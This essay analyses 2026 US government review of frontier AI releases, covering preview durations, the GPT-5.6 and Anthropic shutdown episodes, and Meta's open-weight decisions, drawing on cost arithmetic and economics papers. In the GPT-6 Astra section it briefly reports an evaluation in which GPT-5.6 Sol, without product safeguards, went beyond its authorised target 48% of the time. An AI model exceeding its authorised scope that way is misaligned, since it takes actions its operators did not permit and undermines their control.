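### What a preview teaches, and what publishing gives up

A preview brings in little income, so a developer that runs one without any review must have another reason. In the first example, a two-week preview would cost the leader $34 million in sales. That makes sense only if the developer expects the lessons to be worth at least that much, for instance because it could fix a weak safeguard before millions of people have access. A four-week review would then cost this developer a further $39 million, rather than the $73 million in the table, because it would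 have given up the other $34 million anyway.

Economists disagree about whether waiting or wider use is the better way to learn about a new technology's harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society finds out over time whether a technology is dangerous, however many people use it. They also assume that some industries that adopt it may be unable to go back, and that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Under these assumptions, they prove that gradual adoption is best, starting slowly and usually speeding up as years pass without a disaster. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the irreversible losses grow as it improves.

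To illustrate, they assume that the technology has a 20% chance of proving harmful and that half of the industries using it could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. They stress that nobody knows the true values. They also show that private firms adopt too early, because firms count only the damage they suffer themselves. One remedy they consider is to bar the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough.

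In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If society can still withdraw the technology, this favours adopting it sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each. Adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full use in that period reveals whether the harm is real, and society can stop if it is. The 70% chance of a harmless second period is worth 0.63 if future benefits count for 90% of present ones. This is more than the first-period loss, so adoption is worthwhile overall.

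Gans finds that if society can't withdraw the technology, an optimist should limit its use somewhat, while a moderate pessimist may still want some use in order to learn. A limited preview roughly fits both positions.

Government testing is closer to what Gans calls "lab learning", and a preview is closer to learning by doing. A long government test is more useful when the main dangers show up in a laboratory, as a model's ability to break into a computer might, than when they depend on how large numbers of people behave, which only a wider release can reveal. Both papers are about what is best for society, so they help more in judging whether a review is worth having than in predicting how a company will respond to it.

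Irreversibility does matter to a company's decision. A developer that keeps its weights private can wait for more information and then repair, restrict or withdraw the model. Economists call this an option, and the developer gives up most of it by publishing the weights. In the example above, publishing earned the weaker developer about $6 million more than a staged release. A 2% chance of a $310 million loss would cancel that gain if the developer could have avoided the loss by withdrawing a closed model.

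But this holds only for losses that the developer expects to bear, such as lawsuits or lost customers. If most of the damage would fall on strangers, the developer has little financial reason to keep the ability to withdraw the model, and an exemption for open models will still attract it. The rule would then encourage developers to publish models openly in the cases where being able to withdraw them matters most to everyone else.

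### Rivals that escape the review

The first example assumes that the rival's model arrives on time. If the review also delayed the rival by four weeks, the leader would regain its lost weeks at the end of its model's life. The review would then cost the leader little more than the $5 million in direct expenses and the inconvenience of earning its money a month later. The cost of a review to a developer depends heavily on who else has to go through it.

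Models outside the American framework are several months behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A 30-day review uses up about a quarter of a four-month lead, so a single review would not usually let these rivals catch up, though several long ones might.

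The rivals that matter most are other American developers of closed models. If two of them finish equally good models in the same week and officials review only one, the other developer can sign up customers for a month before the reviewed model is released. A developer whose model falls just short of "state of the art" may benefit from the framework, because it can release its model while the leader waits.

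### What the evidence would have to show

If the arithmetic is roughly right, it has consequences that anyone can check against actual releases:

- Limited previews should last longer for models that officials review than for equally capable models that they don't, and should end soon after the officials finish. If previews are just as long without a review, developers probably wanted them for their own reasons.
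- An exemption for open models should attract developers that earn almost as much from open weights as from closed sales, while the leaders keep their best models closed. The change should come after developers learn of the exemption, and it should involve models that the review would otherwise have covered. The release of an old or weak model's weights proves nothing about avoidance.
- A visible threshold that brings a long wait or heavy costs should produce a cluster of models just below it and a gap just above. A threshold that brings only modest paperwork should affect few models, mainly those that would have landed barely over the line.
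- Developers should launch later in countries with long reviews, and should skip small markets more often than large ones. A developer facing a four-week wait and a $5 million cost in one country alone would leave it out if it expected to earn less than about $230,000 a week there. If the developer also holds back products that the rule does not cover, something else is probably causing the delay.
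- All of these responses should be stronger when a review has no deadline, and weaker when close rivals face the same review at the same time.

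## Did government review cause the limited previews of 2026?

Developers were already giving their strongest models to a few chosen users before any government asked them to, so review did not create the practice. Review probably kept GPT-5.6 from the public for a week or two longer than OpenAI wanted. For part of the summer of 2026, it also gave American officials a say in which customers got access first. By the autumn, developers seemed to be choosing their own first users again, and Anthropic was delaying models for its own reasons.

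### Previews before the June order

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misuse, though no official had asked it to. The release took far longer than any preview in 2026, but OpenAI was publishing weights, so it had more reason to go slowly.

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, warning that the model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, and it ran a similar cybersecurity consortium called Daybreak. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the companies decided who got access and often included big business customers. Limited previews can therefore serve a company's commercial interests as well as protect institutions such as hospitals and banks.

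GPT-5.5-Cyber is a weak precedent for what happened to GPT-5.6, because it was a specialist tool that most ChatGPT users had no need for. Mythos is a better precedent, because Anthropic decided to make ordinary customers wait about two months for anything comparable. The wait ended in early June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards.

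The Mythos preview may even have helped to bring about the review. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the alarm, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks had a political reason to blame Anthropic, but the order of events fits his account: Anthropic judged its own model too dangerous for general release, officials became alarmed, and the executive order followed in June.

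### Anthropic's models go offline

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June reached Anthropic days after the company unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was not strictly a pre-release review, because Fable 5 was already on sale. But it is the clearest case in 2026 of a government changing who could use a model, because Anthropic had already shown what it would do without the letter.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. Officials therefore seem to have cared at least as much about who would use each model as about how dangerous it was. They may have worried less about a power company they knew using Mythos 5 than about millions of strangers using Fable 5, despite its stronger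 safeguards.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If he is right, the shutdown did little to improve safety. But it changed what other developers could expect if they ignored a government request, and OpenAI received one soon afterward.

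### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the new models' abilities before the launch on 26 June. The officials asked for a limited preview, and about 20 partners got access through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. McNeal (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's earlier rollouts had not begun by excluding the public.

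The preview covered the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra, and Luna, the cheapest and fastest of the three models. OpenAI put Terra roughly level with its earlier GPT-5.5, so worry about a leap in general ability explains the limits on Sol much better than those on Terra. All three models had improved at exploiting software flaws on a test called ExploitGym, though, so a company worried about hacking might have held them all back. Even so, a developer acting alone could have released the two smaller models and previewed only Sol.

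During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz reports that Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity all drew scrutiny, so the review went beyond the cyber skills that define a covered model in the June order. Altman said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. If OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as a result, the delay gave the public a somewhat safer product.

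*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had since cleared a wide release. OpenAI began releasing the models to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview started.

When OpenAI announced the preview, it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it helped the administration design a repeatable process for later models. So OpenAI objected to control over access, not to testing itself.

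Its point about defenders is a good one. With only about 20 customers in the preview, nearly all defenders have to wait. A preview gives defenders a useful head start only if it reaches a fair number of them, and the more it reaches, the harder it is for officials to check each name.

### Washington's plans in July

A week after GPT-5.6 became public, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. One source said it would also give the White House control over who could use new models. According to another account in the same report, developers would need explicit government approval for their partners, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

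A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

The denial is accurate about the text of the June order, but it is much harder to reconcile with the treatment of Anthropic's two models or with OpenAI's wait for clearance before it opened GPT-5.6.

However, CNBC's sources were making a forecast, and unnamed officials or executives who dislike a plan have reason to describe it in the most alarming terms. The autumn releases were the first real test of that forecast.

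### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its own program, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that the model was rolling out in ChatGPT by 8 September. Even after that, OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

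*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the stated purpose of the first stage was to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities before everyone had the model. This closely matches the reasoning behind the partner stage in the June order. OpenAI may have come to share the government's view, or it may have arranged its launch in a way it knew officials would like.

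Astra was a more dangerous model than GPT-5.6. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale, a level GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached. The rating means that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. In the hardest hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Sol failed every test, while Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

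Sol's preview lasted 13 days and Astra's about five, even though Astra was the more capable model. If developers simply held stronger models back for longer, Astra's preview would have been the longer one. The government's request is the obvious explanation for the difference, though better safeguards might account for some of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the real product, and Astra never did. OpenAI could reasonably have felt readier to release Astra because it was better behaved, despite its greater capability.

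OpenAI paused Astra about a month before its launch because the model triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). On that account, the company's own rules caused the delay. But the dates would also fit a government review. Officials presented their framework to companies on 4 August, and Astra came out exactly 30 days later, which is the longest period of early access the framework allows. This may well be a coincidence, since the framework doesn't start the early-access period for any particular model on the day of a briefing.

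OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, includes evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private safety laboratory. It is unclear whether American officials had the model before its release or, if they did, for how long.

### The November launches

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialist model for finding and fixing software flaws. Security teams could apply to use the model through Daybreak, which was much the same arrangement as in May, before the June order.

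Four days later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 was open to everyone from the first day, without a preview, although it performed much better than any earlier Anthropic model, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same model without the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply to Anthropic for access through one of two verification programs, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

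Anthropic had come to limit access by version rather than by date. The public gets Fable, the guarded version, immediately and may never get Mythos. Counting days to general availability makes Fable 5.2 look completely open and Mythos 5.2 look permanently closed, although they are the same model under different rules. OpenAI did something similar with Astra by restricting access to its strongest cyber functions.

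OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google's Gemini 4 is also publicly available. Neither release is much help in judging whether government review caused the limited previews, because it is unclear how long any preview or American government test lasted beforehand. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra too, and the model completed all 12 of the institute's hacking tests.

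### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Press reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, described a delay to training. Rojas specified that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

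Amodei wanted the time to better secure the company's model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as people intend. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, which was meant to hold Anthropic to a higher safety standard. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January, it may wait longer.

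The confusion about release arose because Amodei described a second delay in the same essay. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that check a model's use for signs of abuse. It had found that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported this pause, which had no fixed end date. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Models already on sale stayed available.

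Anthropic's stated reasons for these delays did not include a government request. Developers sometimes hold back a model for weeks on their own initiative, even when the delay is expensive.

Anthropic's reasons were partly political, though. Ortutay reports that Amodei used the essay to call for laws that would require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and that could block the training or deployment of dangerous ones. Showing that a leading company can withstand a delay makes such laws easier to argue for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the general strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a company's safety practices because recruits, customers and journalists reward those practices. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for such reasons.

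Anthropic also had grounds to expect stricter rules. Johnson notes that the announcement came less than a month after midterm elections marked by a backlash against AI, and that the Democrats' leader in the House had promised to make regulation a priority. A company that expects a compulsory test next year has reason to fix its safeguards now, so the prospect of review can delay a model's release before any law requires it.

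### The releases compared

The table counts days from a model's announcement to the day when ordinary customers began to get it.

| Model | Announced | Days to general availability | Who chose the first users | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About nine months, for the full-size model | OpenAI | Possible misuse |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Partners only | Anthropic | Skill at finding software flaws |
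| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Vetted defenders only | OpenAI | Defensive security work |
| Fable 5 | Early June 2026 | 0, then offline for 18 days | Open to all at launch | Shutdown: national security |
| Mythos 5 | Early June 2026 | Selected organisations only, after a two-week shutdown | Officials approved the limited return | National security |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 13 | Officials approved each customer, by Altman's account | Government request; OpenAI's own doubts about misuse |
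| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | About 5 | OpenAI, through Daybreak | Time for businesses to fix vulnerabilities |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | By application only | OpenAI, through Daybreak | Defensive security work |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 0 | Open to all at launch | Safeguards strong enough for all users |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By application only | Anthropic | Lacks Fable's safeguards |

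The claim that review caused the limited previews could mean that review started staged release, slowed it down, or let the government pick the first users. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Did review start staged release?

Government review did not cause the limited previews of 2026. Three of the releases in the table came before the June order, and the companies planned all three themselves. Meta's private preview of Muse Spark in April is a fourth example.

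A narrower claim, that government review helped make limited previews a habit at OpenAI, is more plausible. Before June, OpenAI had restricted a specialist model to vetted users but released its mainstream models straight to the public. In June, at the government's request, it also limited access at a mainstream launch, including to the cheapest model in the family. OpenAI then used a partner stage again for Astra. It may have found the June preview useful or expected officials to ask again, and in either case the review could have influenced its choice.

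But not every leading developer has adopted the practice. Anthropic, which had suffered more than OpenAI from government intervention, released Fable 5.2 to everyone at once.

### Did review make releases slower?

Government review very probably delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, by between a few days and two weeks. The delay was 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have opened the models to everyone on 26 June, or about eight if it would have run a short preview like Astra's. OpenAI also gave uncertainty about misuse as a reason for a phased release, so the review may have added less than eight days.

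The timing of the preview's end is the best evidence that officials were setting the pace. OpenAI opened access to the models within about a day of the news that the Commerce Department had cleared them. A company running a preview for its own purposes would stop when it had learned enough, which would coincide with the end of a government test only by luck. However, officials may have finished then because OpenAI had just fixed the problems they had raised, and a careful company might have wanted those fixes anyway.

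An extra eight days is not much. It would cost the leading developer in the previous section's invented example about $19 million. Going 18 days without Fable 5 hurt Anthropic more, because its customers lost a product they had already begun to use.

The autumn figures suggest, but can't establish, that review had stopped slowing releases. In June, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, so the public could see the delay. The executive order puts government access before the partner stage, so the table can miss the delay it causes. If a developer gave officials a model for 30 days and then ran a five-day preview, its release would be delayed by up to 35 days, but the table would show only five. Fable 5.2's zero days may likewise follow a long wait that nobody outside saw.

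To measure the effect properly, one would need to know when each model met the developer's own standards for release, when officials received it, and when they finished reviewing it. The companies know these dates. Without them, a shorter preview could equally mean that the review has become quicker or that it now happens out of public view.

The administration also faced pressure to keep delays short. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks then said that America would lose the AI race if it was slowed down by rules that the rest of the world ignored. If the administration listens to him, it will be reluctant to hold an American model for long.

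### Did the government choose the first users?

Government review largely caused the limited previews of June and July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that officials had individually approved each partner, which matches Altman's memo to his staff. Stan called the arrangement the first of its kind for an American frontier model. The limited return of Mythos 5 on the same day also suggests that government review led to the restrictions.

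Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it drew up its own list and sent Washington a copy. Altman's account to his employees is probably more accurate, since he had less need to be diplomatic with them. OpenAI most likely proposed the first users itself, and the government could veto them.

A veto is still a considerable power. An approved business could use a new model for almost two weeks before its competitors, and OpenAI had not named any of the customers when the preview began. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials could also one day be vetting customers for a business that the government partly owns. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing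 a possible government stake, according to Quartz.

The government's control over who became a partner doesn't seem to have lasted in the same form. CNBC's sources had expected government approval of partners to become the rule and company programs to fade. Instead, customers got access to both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak, and Anthropic runs the verification programs for Mythos 5.2. Officials may still have seen the partner lists, since developers don't have to announce that they consulted officials. OpenAI also learned in June what sort of customer officials will accept, so it can leave doubtful ones off its list without being asked.

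## Do review rules push companies toward open weights or away from them?

No large developer has clearly changed its mind about publishing weights because of a review rule. The American framework exempts open-weight models, which should encourage companies to publish. Meta promised the weights of a large model six days after officials explained the exemption, but it had been planning to publish since April, and it kept its strongest models closed. Some people worry that developers will instead stop publishing weights if they are held responsible for what others do with their models. They raised this concern most loudly in California in 2024, over a bill that never became law.

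Exempting open models from review gives developers a reason to publish their weights, because they avoid its cost. A rule that covers open and closed models alike removes that reason, and the developer of an open model still can't fix the copies that other people hold. If the law also holds the developer responsible for later misuse, the developer remains at legal risk for as long as people use those copies.

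### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta is a good test of the exemption because it earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give models away without losing its main source of income. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) traces the company's open releases back to the first Llama models in February 2023. Its commitment later weakened. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would "raise novel safety concerns", which Fortune (2025) took as a sign that Meta might publish less. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was Meta's first fully closed model, according to crypto.news.

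| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Meta's plan to publish versions of its new models becomes known |
| 8 April | Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model |
| 24 July | Meta signs an industry letter in defence of open weights |
| 4 August | Officials tell companies that the framework exempts open models |
| 10 August | Meta publishes a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promises the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |
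| 2 September | Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights |
| 15 October | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, while its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, stays closed |

Meta's promise of 10 August was probably not a response to the briefing it attended on 4 August. Six days is very little time to make such a decision, write a 6,500-word essay defending it and prepare Glimmer for release. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had also made the same case for open models in the Wall Street Journal in July. Meta may have guessed then that an exemption was coming, but that can't explain a plan that was already public in April, two months before the executive order.

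According to Axios, Meta's April plan was also to keep some parts of the models proprietary and make sure that open versions added no new safety risks. The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* adds that the largest models would not be public at all. In October Meta roughly followed this plan when it published a capable model with extra safety training and kept its most advanced one to itself.

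### What the exemption could have saved Meta

The framework gives officials access to a model before its release. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model when Zuckerberg promised to publish its weights, so publishing them could not have helped Meta avoid a review of the original launch. The exemption would have helped only if officials had treated the open version as a new release.

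Muse Spark 1.3 is a better test, because Meta launched it four weeks after the briefing. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. If officials agreed that 1.3 was state of the art, Meta could have avoided the review by publishing the weights on the first day, but it chose not to. Meta would not have needed that exemption if officials disagreed, since no review would have applied, and it might also have been willing to refuse the review, which was voluntary.

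Officials may well have disagreed, since Ramkumar's sources thought the framework might not cover Meta anyway. A company outside the framework gains nothing from publishing now, but it might later if its models improve.

Even then, it could not rely on the exemption. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency on the American briefing, adds that exempt open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. If that is right, an open model could lose the exemption just when it became strong enough for the exemption to be valuable.

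Wang gave a different reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, saying that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). By security he could have meant the risk of misuse or of helping competitors. Either way, Meta was willing to give up the exemption for its best model.

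### Meta's stated reasons

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg bases the case for open models on the balance of power. He argues that AI is safest when many people have it, because people with competing interests keep one another in check. In his example, someone who had the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but the courts would become fairer if everyone had one. Similarly, he thinks one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to repair their own systems.

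The comparison with lawyers leaves out timing. Both sides of a lawsuit get to respond before the judge decides, but a hospital may not get to fix its software before somebody attacks it. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he wants AI companies to help the government protect critical systems early.

The essay doesn't mention the exemption, but this is only weak evidence that the exemption didn't matter, because a company that published a model to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to say so. Zuckerberg's remarks about delay are more revealing. He writes that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month", about the length of the framework's review, could put the country's lead at risk, and that even a two-month lead over rivals is very valuable.

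But Zuckerberg also proposes that leading developers give officials unfinished versions of their models during training, along with technical staff. The government would see a model earlier than under the framework and could finish its preparations without delaying the launch. He seems to object much more to waiting than to testing. His proposal would suit him nearly as well as the exemption does, and it would also apply to closed models.

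Meta's open release was slow even though it avoided a government review. Zuckerberg promised the Muse Spark 1.2 weights within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and Muse Spark Open arrived 66 days later, more than twice the length of the longest review. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, then tested it against its own release thresholds. Some of the time may have gone to engineering, such as getting the model to run on desktop computers. But Meta had a reason to move slowly even without a regulator, because nobody can recall published weights.

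### Commercial reasons for publishing

Competition with China explains the timing of the August announcement at least as well as the exemption does. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which anyone could download, less than a month earlier. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to beat them. Kitson reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States.

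Nolan's less flattering explanation is that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The weaker developer in the earlier two-firm example also had less to lose by publishing. Llama had already brought Meta influence among software developers, while Meta's rivals earned more from selling access. Meta can also use the Muse models in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its glasses even if others have copies.

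The licences suggest that Meta still wants to earn money from the models directly. It released Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any commercial use. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, is under Meta's own licence, with what the company calls "limited commercial terms". Many developers can use that model for free, and the word "many" implies that some can't.

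Kitson suggests that European law was another motive, since the AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork. This is less convincing because the exemption requires a free and open licence, which Meta's special terms may not satisfy, and it ends once a model counts as a systemic risk.

Muse Spark Open may well have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. It uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, the model would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a company of Meta's size. If it did, publishing the weights did not exempt Meta from the most important duties.

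Meta's earlier plan, its rivals and its business model are together enough to explain the October release without the exemption. The exemption may still have made the decision a little easier, for instance by reassuring the company's lawyers.

### Nvidia, Reflection AI and OpenAI

Other American developers had also chosen their approach before August 2026. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had been publishing its Nemotron models for years. It profits when other companies run open models because they need chips to do it. Reflection AI, a start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 on a promise to build open frontier models. The exemption removed a possible obstacle to Reflection's plan but wasn't the reason for it.

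After the delay to GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the strongest reason of the three to respond, and it already had experience publishing models, having released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Yet it kept its flagships GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra closed after learning of the exemption, as we would expect of a leading developer based on the earlier arithmetic. Anthropic has never published an open-weight model, and that did not change in the autumn.

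None of these companies is known to have cited the exemption as a reason for a release. A few months is also a short time to look for an effect, because a developer that decided in August to build its next model for open release might not have it ready until 2027.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In the summer of 2026, companies that already published weights realistically faced either an exemption or a restriction. After Kimi K3 appeared, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The shutdown of Fable 5 was also recent.

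On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Reflection AI.

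The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a ban would be a mistake. They say attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that they could not see in a closed one. They also warn that concentrating AI in a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to aim protections at demonstrated harms.

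They recommend rigorous evaluation and do not ask for an exemption from testing. But a rule that applies only after harm has been demonstrated is poorly suited to open weights, because nobody can withdraw them by then.

Many of the companies that signed the letter would profit from wider use of open models. Chip makers and cloud companies earn money whenever someone runs one, and software firms want cheap models to build on. OpenAI and Google have less to gain, and embarrassment may be part of why they signed later. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that attention had quickly turned to their absence. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models, and considers the worry reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

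Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as the most prominent holdout, accused of wanting to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied for the company on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals.

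He wanted mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller models from start-ups and universities. He rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions for each model, and accepted that some open models might pass.

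Testing open and closed models equally would remove the incentive the exemption gives companies to publish weights. The tests would probably also be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to consider what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards. Anthropic would face the same tests, but it sells closed models, so it would lose nothing if the tests discouraged open ones. Masnick thinks the company's position amounts to opposing whatever makes open models good, partly because Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. His criticism is stronger on distillation than on testing, since a test that exempts weak models would not apply to most open models.

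Eleven days after the letter, officials told companies at a briefing that open models were exempt. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's, says the exemption also covered Chinese open models and describes it as a setback for Amodei. It also reports that Sean Cairncross, whose office hosted the briefing, had recently told a security conference that the government wanted to support American open-source AI.

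This sequence raises the possibility that companies that already wanted to publish their weights persuaded the government to exempt them, which would reverse the usual account that the exemption led companies to publish. The framework document is dated 31 July, a week after the letter, so the letter could have influenced it, but officials may equally have decided earlier for their own reasons. If lobbying did play a part, comparing the number of open releases before and after August would overstate the rule's effect, because the companies' existing plans would have contributed to both the exemption and the releases.

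### Chinese developers

China's filing rules probably do little to explain why Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. The rules may not cover a company that only publishes weights, but this gives the leading companies only a small advantage. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chatbots in China, so they have to file anyway. To avoid filing, they would have to give up their home consumer market, which none of them has done. The rules could matter more to the release decisions of a research laboratory or start-up with no public product.

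Publishing open weights was already well established in China when the government proposed export controls in October 2026, so the draft controls cannot explain the practice. Their effect on future releases is uncertain. They treat open-source exports more lightly, which favours publishing a model over installing a restricted one on a customer's computers abroad. But they don't restrict online access, so a developer worried about licences might find it easiest to keep the weights in China and sell access.

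Competition better explains why Chinese companies publish weights. Masnick argues that it is the best way to win users from American models that are stronger but closed. If a generation of programmers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models become the base for later products, as the free operating system Linux did for much of the internet. Chinese models also compete on price, and Guancha describes them as slightly weaker than the American leaders but attractive because they cost much less.

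Publishing weights may also help Chinese companies with two problems abroad that would exist even without China's filing system. Foreign businesses that distrust Chinese servers can run the models on their own machines. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and a developer with too few to serve users worldwide can let other companies host its models.

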